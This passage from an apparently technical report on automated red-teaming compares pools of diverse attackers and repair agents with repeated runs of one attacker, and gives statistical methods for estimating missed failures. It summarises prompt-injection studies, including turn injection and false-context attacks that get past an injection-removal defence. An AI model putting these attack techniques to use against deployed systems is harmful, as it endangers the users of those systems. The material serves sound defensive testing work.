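| One simple agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
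| Three copies of the simple agent, 60 seconds each | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Three different agents, 60 seconds each | 16 | 2 | 2 |

Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between quantity and diversity. But both attacks in the last row came from the agent with the simplest search. The other two agents, one using targeted prompts and the other bonus rewards, found none. Three copies of the simple agent also found two types of attack, with one more attack in total, so differences between the agents can't explain the second type. Restarting every 60 seconds might explain it, although there are very few attacks to support that.

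Chance could account for the whole table. In a separate test, the researchers ran one version of the search with five random seeds and got 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 flagged cases. Every run in the main comparison used the seed that had produced 16. The three copies still flagged 7, 0 and 0 cases, because the target's replies also vary. Elsewhere in the study, one simple agent searched for 150 seconds with a filter against suspicious prompts switched on. It found six verified attacks of three types, which is more attacks and more types than any row of the table.

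*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* ran each attacker 100 times and describes single-run results as insufficient. The main comparison by Bhatt and colleagues reports only single-run results. It also compares an enhanced agent with pools made mostly of simple ones, so it can't separate the effect of pooling from the effect of the enhancements. Including a pool of three enhanced agents would have helped.

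The study also increased the number of agents from one to 100, giving each a different seed and 60 seconds. About 20 agents were enough to find four types of attack. Adding the remaining 80 or so raised the number of verified attacks to 54 but revealed no new types.

This result is a useful warning about repetition, but it is weak evidence about variety because the agents differed only in their seeds. The budget also grew with each added agent. The study lists only about five types of attack, which left little room for the count to rise. With the filter on, pools of every size found only one type, and even the best possible pool might have found no others.

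### Generalists, specialists and selectors

A general attacker can leave a good technique underused. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to "turn injection", which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The unrestricted attacker could search for the same technique, but evidently didn't develop it as far.

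This supports giving each member of a pool its own technique, but it equally supports replacing the generalist with the specialist, which broke 64% of the scenarios by itself. Together, the two could have broken between 64% and 100%, depending on how much their successes overlapped.

Technique matters especially when the target's defence was built for one kind of attack. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) studied 90 cases in which planted text tampers with the user's own task, for example by inflating a refund. For each case, they wrote attacks that aim at the same harm but each change a different one of the target's beliefs. One attack might order the larger refund, while another might misstate what a displayed price includes or falsely report the authorised amount.

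A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of direct orders to 2.4%. Attacks that misrepresented what a figure meant still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and false claims about the current situation succeeded 12.1% of the time. A red team that used only direct orders would have overrated the defence.

These averages come from prepared texts, not competing attackers, and they don't show whether different kinds of attack worked on different cases. If they did, a pool would find more failures than one specialist, but one specialist is enough if false claims about the current state succeed wherever the other attacks do.

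*Red-Bandit* (2025) trains a pool of experts, one for each attack style. A selector tries them on the target and increasingly chooses those that work. According to the paper, the system's performance should approach that of the best expert when the query budget is large.

That is a sensible way to raise the success rate when nobody knows in advance which style will work. But the pool can then do no better than its best expert. Once the selector has found that expert, it gains little by using the others, even if they would reveal different failures. A tester who wants distinct failures would have to reward the selector for finding new ones, much as testers use novelty rewards with a single attacker.

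### Repairing flaws as a nearby test

Research on software repair offers a clearer comparison, because every agent works from the same list of flaws and tests show which ones it fixed. As in red-teaming, a pool succeeds on a flaw if any one of its agents does.

Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHISLAND*, describe a repair system built for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its five agents follow different workflows and use models such as o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each agent five times on 92 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Because the paper lists the result for every flaw, one can also calculate what smaller groups of agents would have fixed:

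| Agents | Runs | Flaws fixed, out of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeLike | 5 | 72 |
| Martian | 5 | 76 |
| Vincent | 5 | 83 |
| MultiRetrieval | 5 | 84 |
| Prism | 5 | 84 |
| Prism and MultiRetrieval | 10 | 85 |
| Prism and Vincent | 10 | 86 |
| Prism, MultiRetrieval and Vincent | 15 | 87 |
| All five | 25 | 87 |

The full pool fixed three more flaws than either of the best agents, but it had five times as many runs. The extra runs probably can't explain the difference. In a preliminary study, only ClaudeLike fixed anything new on its fifth run, so another 20 runs of Prism might have added very little. This isn't certain, because an agent that fixes a flaw once in 20 attempts would probably not fix it in five.

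Prism left eight flaws unfixed. The other agents fixed three of them, and none fixed the remaining five. If the agents really had levelled off, another run of the best attacker would add nothing, but a different attacker could still help.

The table also shows why individual scores are a poor guide to choosing a partner. MultiRetrieval fixed one more flaw than Vincent, but Vincent was the better partner for Prism because it fixed two flaws that Prism had missed, while MultiRetrieval fixed only one. ClaudeLike and Martian fixed no flaws that the other three had missed.

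In use, each PatchIsland worker tries agents in a set order, moving to the next only if one fails, and the system takes the first patch that passes its checks. It fixed 84 of the 92 flaws, the same number that Prism and MultiRetrieval each fixed in five runs. It probably needed fewer runs, since its first-choice agent produced 91% of the successful patches. But a fair comparison would also let a single agent stop after its first success, which the study doesn't test.

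Variety did make the system more reliable. During the competition, Martian failed when a tool for navigating code didn't start, and MultiRetrieval ran into a provider's usage limits, but other agents kept working. A varied red team could likewise continue if one model refuses a task or its provider has an outage, a protection that repeated runs of the same model wouldn't give.

The counts of fixed flaws may include patches that only hide the problem, because a patch counts as a success if it stops the original crash and passes the available tests. In the competition, the system submitted 42 patches and the organisers accepted 31. For flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, which lacked good tests, 10 of its 14 patches were wrong.

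Kim and colleagues also found that fast, careless agents tended to win when all the agents ran at once and the system took the first patch that passed. They therefore ranked the agents and ran the more trustworthy ones first. A red team that pools all its findings wouldn't lose a good attacker's result this way, but it would face the same problem if it stopped at the first reported failure.

### When models succeed on the same flaws

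An earlier repair study found a much smaller gain from using a pool. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) gave 14 language models one attempt to fix each of 56 flaws in Java code. The two best models each fixed 14 flaws, and all 14 models together fixed 18. Only two flaws were fixed by exactly one model. Garg and Degiovanni conclude that combining these models offers limited benefit and that most of the gain would come from using the best one.

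The comparison favours the pool, which had 14 attempts at each flaw while the best model had one, yet the pool fixed only four more flaws. Repeated attempts by the best model might have fixed some of those four, but the study didn't test this.

However, the count of flaws fixed by exactly one model may understate the pool's variety, because adding a near-copy of a model can lower the count without changing which flaws the pool covers. Eight of the 14 models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, so a flaw that only GPT-4 and a similar GPT version could fix counts as shared. The same problem affects the study of 24 configurations, which included three GLM models and three versions of Claude.

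The task also limited every model in the same way, since each received the same prompt and saw only the faulty function. One repair needed a newer version of a software library as well as a change to the code, and none of the models made both changes. The researchers suggest that this was because the library setting lay outside the code they gave the models. Giving one model access to the whole project might supply that missing information, which adding another model with the same limited view can't do.

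Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2026), in *QuiLL*, found a similar overlap in the flaws that models detect. They showed five older models short pieces of real code containing 15 known vulnerabilities, and the repaired versions, and asked whether each piece was vulnerable and why. Nearly every model correctly identified and explained certain vulnerabilities, while no model correctly explained several others.

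GPT-4 had the broadest coverage. Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3 and Phi-4 did well only on part of what GPT-4 covered, so adding them to a pool with GPT-4 gains nothing.

The evidence for that pattern is a chart of successes on only 15 vulnerabilities, not a measurement of overlap. The models were also weak at the task. GPT-4, the best of them, gave both a correct answer and a correct explanation only 32.8% of the time when it had similar examples to refer to. Judging a short piece of code also leaves less room for variety than searching a whole program, where attackers can look in different places. This may be one reason findings from the production codebase were more varied.

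### Which results survive an equal-budget test

The next table sorts the comparisons by budget. It includes HoF-Bench's search for known flaws and the prompt-injection experiment by Jain and colleagues, both from earlier in the report.

| Comparison | Pool's result | Single attacker's or agent's result | Equal budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoF-Bench | 68 flaws in four runs | 65 flaws in four runs | Yes, in runs |
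| Bhatt and colleagues | 2 attacks of 2 types in 180 seconds | 5 attacks of 1 type in 180 seconds | Yes, in time |
| 24 configurations on one codebase | 265 root causes in 48 runs | 160 root causes in two runs | No |
| PatchIsland's agents | 87 repairs in 25 runs | 84 repairs in five runs | No |
| Garg and Degiovanni | 18 repairs with 14 attempts per flaw | 14 repairs with one attempt per flaw | No |
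| Jain and colleagues | 25 to 53 successful inputs in 315 trials | 15 to 24 successful inputs in 105 trials | No |

Neither equal-budget result shows a clear gain from using different attackers. HoF-Bench's pool was only three flaws ahead. In the other experiment, the only one of the two that targeted a language model, copies of one simple agent found as many types as the mixed pool.

The unequal comparisons support a narrower claim, that other models and agents find real failures, or make repairs, that the best one has missed after a few runs. PatchIsland provides the best evidence that more runs wouldn't have closed the gap, because its strongest agents had almost stopped improving. GLM-5.3 was still finding dozens of new root causes in its second run, so more runs might have closed much of the gap between 160 and 265.

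## How to test whether a pool is worth its cost

Most of the comparisons so far gave the pool more runs than the single attacker. A red team can run a fairer test on its own target, because it controls the budget and can apply the same rules to every finding. It can also use the overlap between runs to estimate how many failures it has missed, although that estimate is often too low.

### An equal-cost test

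The test compares spending the whole budget on repeated runs of the best attacker with spending the same budget on a pool, which may include that attacker.

1. Run each candidate a few times as a pilot. Use the results to choose the best single attacker and the pool's members, then set them aside.
2. Give each plan the same total budget. Include the cost of the models, the target's replies and the staff time needed to check reports.
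3. Carry out each plan several times with new random seeds.
4. Combine all the reports in one list, remove the attackers' names and shuffle it. Confirm each failure and merge duplicates under a rule chosen in advance.
5. Give each distinct failure $j$ a severity weight $w_j$, and calculate the yield of each repetition:

$$\text{yield}=\frac{\sum_j w_j}{\text{total cost}}.$$

6. Compare the plans' average yields, and check whether the gap is large relative to the variation between repetitions.

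The pilot runs should be set aside because the attacker that did best in a few runs was probably partly lucky, as the top solvers on Hong and Page's ring were. If two attackers are close, each should get its own plan of repeated runs. Each plan needs several seeds because a single seed can be badly misleading. In the Go-Explore experiments, the averages seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but Bhatt and colleagues checked only one ordering of the five seeds.

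Checking reported jailbreaks can cost more than running the attacks. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool whose reported jailbreaks were mostly refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that common pattern-matching judges accept about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. With such a judge, a person would check about 2.3 reports to find each real success if the attacker succeeds 20% of the time, but about 17 if it succeeds 2% of the time.

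The cost of checking findings can also change which attacker is cheaper. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.05 per confirmed security flaw and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.87, but 16.8% of Flash's findings failed review, compared with 5.9% of Sol's. If checking each finding costs more than about $6, Sol becomes cheaper per confirmed flaw.

A tester can confirm failures as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does, by checking whether each failure recurs in independent trials and having experts audit a sample of the reports.

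Weighting flaws by severity can also change the winner. The study of 24 configurations gave critical flaws a weight of 5, high 4, medium 3 and low 2. GLM-5.3 found more root causes per run than GPT-5.6 Luna, but Luna found more that were critical or high (60.5 against 57). The models assigned the severities themselves, and feedback from the software's maintainers suggested that the models usually overstated them. Reporting the result both with and without weights is therefore sensible.

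### Overlap and contribution

The *Jaccard overlap* of two sets of findings is the number they share divided by the number of distinct findings in both:

$$J(S_A,S_B)=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}.$$

If A finds 40 failures, B finds 30 and they share 20, the overlap is 20 out of 50 distinct failures, or 0.4. Two runs of the same attacker also find different failures. In the 24-configuration study, the overlap between two runs of one configuration ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. A tester therefore needs to know the overlap between repeated runs of A, and between repeated runs of B, before treating 0.4 as strong evidence that A and B differ.

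The earlier example with six easy and four hard failures shows why both matter. The last column is the expected number of shared failures divided by the expected total.

| Runs | Failures found by both | Failures found by either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 4.90 | 6.70 | 0.73 |
| A and B | 3.36 | 7.24 | 0.46 |
| B and B | 2.52 | 7.08 | 0.36 |

A run of A and a run of B overlap far less than two runs of A do. But two runs of B overlap even less, so part of the difference between A and B is B's inconsistency from run to run.

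Overlap also depends on how many failures each attacker finds. If A finds 100 failures and B finds 20, all of which A also found, their overlap is only 0.2 even though B adds no new failures.

*Marginal contribution* avoids this problem by counting only the new failures that a run adds. After a run of A, B's marginal contribution is $|S_B\setminus S_A|$, the number of failures that B found and A didn't. The tester should compare it with the marginal contribution of a second run of A, averaged over several pairs of runs.

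An attacker's *leave-one-out contribution* is the number of failures a finished pool would lose without it. This number helps you decide which attacker to drop, but only one at a time, because two near-copies can each score zero even when dropping both would lose many failures.

### Comparing discovery curves at equal effort

A discovery curve shows how the number of distinct failures grows with the number of runs or the money spent. Ecologists draw the same curve for species. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity* (Gotelli, Chao and Colwell, 2024) compares two imaginary woods with 20 tree species each. In the first, all species are equally common, and two samples of 20 trees contain 15 and 13 species. In the second, one species makes up 81% of the trees, and two samples of the same size contain only three and four species.

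They warn against correcting for unequal samples by dividing the number of species by the sampling effort, because this makes small samples look better than they are. An attacker that finds 20 failures in one run isn't necessarily better than one that finds 60 in five (12 per run), because the second may also have found 20 or more in its first run. The yield formula above avoids this problem only because both plans cost the same.

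*Rarefaction* solves this by scaling the larger sample down. Suppose an attacker found $S_{\text{obs}}$ failures in $T$ runs, and failure $i$ appeared in $y_i$ of them. The average number found in $t$ of those runs is

$$S(t)=S_{\text{obs}}-\sum_i\binom{T-y_i}{t}\bigg/\binom{T}{t}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $t$ runs, picked at random, all missed failure $i$. For example, suppose four runs of A found 25 failures, of which 10 appeared in one run, 6 in two, 4 in three and 5 in all four. The curve is then:

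| Runs of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distinct failures | 13.5 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 |

If one run each of A and B found 21 failures on average, the pair would beat two runs of A, though not four. When runs differ in price, the tester can compare the curves at equal cost instead.

Extending a curve beyond the data is riskier. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) found that their estimates were accurate over short ranges but less reliable over long ones. The usual advice is to extend the curve to at most twice the number of runs already made.

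### Estimating what both attackers missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Since 1992, software engineers have used this method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Each inspector's findings count as one catch, and each attacker's could too.

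Suppose again that A finds 40 failures, B finds 30 and they share 20. B found half of A's failures. If B is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 failures are half of the total, so there are 60. The general formula is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{40\times30}{20}=60.$$

A and B found 50 distinct failures together, which leaves an estimated 10 unseen.

But B is probably better at finding the failures that A found, because some are easy for both. If $a$ and $b$ are the chances that A and B find a given failure, the estimate is roughly

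$$\hat N\approx N\,\frac{E[a]\,E[b]}{E[a]\,E[b]+\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}.$$

This covariance equals the covariance between the attackers' miss probabilities. When it is positive, the estimate is too low. In the example with six easy and four hard failures, the formula gives about 8.3 failures instead of 10. A and B together find 7.2 of the 10 on average, so a tester relying on the estimate would expect about one more failure when nearly three remain.

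Shared blind spots make the error worse. If there were 40 more failures that neither A nor B could ever find, the counts for A and B would still be 40, 30 and 20. The estimate would still be 10 unseen failures, but the true number would be 50.

Capture-recapture can be just as wrong on real data. In the 24-configuration study, Gemma-4-31B's second run found every root cause from its first run again, so the method would estimate a total of 23 root causes, all of which Gemma had already found. The other configurations found 242 more.

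Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true count was known. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and simultaneously stopped the systems that delivered two of their logs. An estimate based on those two logs was too low by 54 actions on average, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When the two logs were merged and compared with a record of the environment's final state, which lost information for different reasons, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs. The second estimate also used a wider type of interval, and the result comes from a single test system. Nothing in the bad estimates showed that they were wrong, so a tester can't detect shared blind spots from the estimate itself.

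*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that estimates based on human inspections also tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. It recommends a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If each list in the example contained five extra false reports, the estimate would rise from 60 to 79. If instead the tester failed to match five of the 20 shared failures across the lists, it would rise to 80. A plausible total may therefore result from errors that cancel.

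*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) offers a more cautious approach, in which the user sets a limit on how strongly the lists might depend on each other and gets a wider range of possible totals. Choosing that limit is difficult because it can't be determined from the lists alone.

### What rare findings imply

With more than two runs, a tester can also learn from the failures that appeared only once or twice. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the basic idea while breaking German ciphers. If $n$ independent attempts produced $f_1$ findings that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next attempt produces something new is about

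$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input is like an animal in a survey, and the path it takes through the program is its species. In one example, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million.

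The fuzzer hadn't caused any crashes. A first crash would count as a new species, so the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. A tester who finds no failures can report this limit, but it covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate and doesn't apply to a different attacker.

Böhme estimated the total number of paths with the *Chao1* formula, which adds approximately $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number already found, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of paths that appeared exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was definitely too low. One likely reason is that the formula assumes independent draws, while the fuzzer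 builds on earlier successes, as most automated attackers do.

Red teams also make far fewer attempts than fuzzers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general bound on the error of the Good-Turing estimate. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 10,000 independent attempts but 36 points with 200. These are worst-case margins, and the usual error should be smaller.

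Counting whole runs avoids some of these problems, because separate runs are independent even if the attacker adapts within each one. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the numbers of failures that appeared in exactly one and exactly two of $T$ runs. The *Chao2* estimate is

$$\hat S=S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}.$$

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, derive it from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that one run finds failure $i$, then

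$$\Big[\sum_i(1-\pi_i)^T\Big]\Big[\sum_i\pi_i^2(1-\pi_i)^{T-2}\Big]\ge\Big[\sum_i\pi_i(1-\pi_i)^{T-1}\Big]^2.$$

The first bracket is the expected number of unseen failures. The other two are multiples of the expected values of $Q_2$ and $Q_1$, which the tester can observe. The result is a lower bound because failures that no run has found may be much harder to find than those that appeared once.

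In the rarefaction example, $T=4$, $Q_1=10$ and $Q_2=6$, so the formula adds an estimated 6.25 undiscovered failures to the 25 found. A fifth run of A should find about $Q_1/T=2.5$ new failures. A run of B that costs the same is the better choice if it adds more than 2.5.

The bound can be far below the real total, as it is for GLM-5.3's two runs, because failures that an attacker can never find don't affect its counts. For a pool, $T$ should be the number of full rounds, each with one run of every member, because the formula assumes that every run has the same chance of finding a given failure. Even then, the bound leaves out failures that no member can find.

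These estimates also depend heavily on the rule for merging duplicates. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short statements by the words they shared. With a strict rule, nearly every statement looked new and the total seemed unlimited. With a looser rule, the same data gave totals of about 191 for one task and 550 for another.

False reports cause similar trouble because they often appear only once. The software security company Snyk (2026) repeatedly used language models to search the same code for flaws. Of 161 findings that weren't on its reference list, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs and 22 in all five. If the 80 are real, many more flaws probably remain, but if most are false, the formula would mainly be predicting more false reports.

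### Choosing the members one at a time

The value of an attacker depends on which others are already in the pool. When attackers work separately, each new one can only add failures that the rest missed, so its expected contribution shrinks or stays the same as the pool grows. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*. If $f(P)$ is the expected weighted number of failures that pool $P$ finds, and $P$ is part of a larger pool $R$, then adding attacker $x$ satisfies

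$$f(P\cup\{x\})-f(P)\ \ge\ f(R\cup\{x\})-f(R).$$

This suggests a *greedy* method, which starts with the best attacker and keeps adding the run with the largest marginal gain. The options always include another run of an attacker already in the pool.

Suppose a target has 20 failures, and a tester can choose from three attackers whose runs cost the same:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding each of 10 easy failures | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
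| Chance of finding each of 6 medium failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of finding each of 4 unusual failures | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Expected failures in one run | 12.2 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| Expected gain after one run of A | 2.59 | 2.49 | 3.36 |
| Expected gain after one run each of A and C | 2.07 | 1.98 | 1.37 |

B is the second-strongest attacker but the worst choice for the second run, because it finds the same kinds of failure as A and is no better at any of them. On its own, C finds fewer than half as many failures as B, but it is the best addition to A because it finds the unusual ones. After one run each of A and C, the best third run is another run of A. If a run of C, including checking, cost more than about 1.3 times as much as a run of A, a second run of A would be the better choice per dollar.

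George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, for a fixed number of choices, the greedy method achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result. For two runs, the guarantee is 75%. The guarantee requires equal costs and accurate estimates of each gain, and it doesn't apply to a relay, where an attacker may become *more* useful once another has supplied a near miss.

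*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives an example in which the greedy method narrowly fails to find the best pool. Attacker 1 always finds failure X. Attacker 2 finds X 40% of the time, Y 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. Attacker 3 does the same with X and Z. With two runs, the greedy method picks attacker 1 and then one of the others, finding 1.4 failures on average. Attackers 2 and 3 together average 1.44, so the best pair leaves out the strongest attacker.

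Bubeck and colleagues also propose a method, Good-UCB, for choosing among searchers when nobody knows the gains in advance. It calculates a Good-Turing estimate for each searcher by counting the findings that have appeared exactly once in the whole search and came from that searcher, then dividing by the searcher's number of attempts. It adds a bonus for searchers with few attempts, since their estimates are less certain, and gives the next attempt to the searcher with the highest total. They designed it to find dangerous faults in simulated power grids, where each attempt is an independent draw. An attacker that learns as it goes would break that assumption, and its early results could understate how useful it would later become.

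No selection method can help if all the candidates miss the same failures, so it is worth including tools that work very differently. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared language models with Snyk's static scanner, which checks code against rules without running it, and used the scanner's findings as the list of flaws to find. One version of Claude Opus 4.6 reported every SQL injection flaw on that list but only 8% of the missing resource limits. Because the list came from the scanner, the comparison can't show how many real flaws the scanner would add. A tester would have to confirm the scanner's extra reports and include the cost of checking them.
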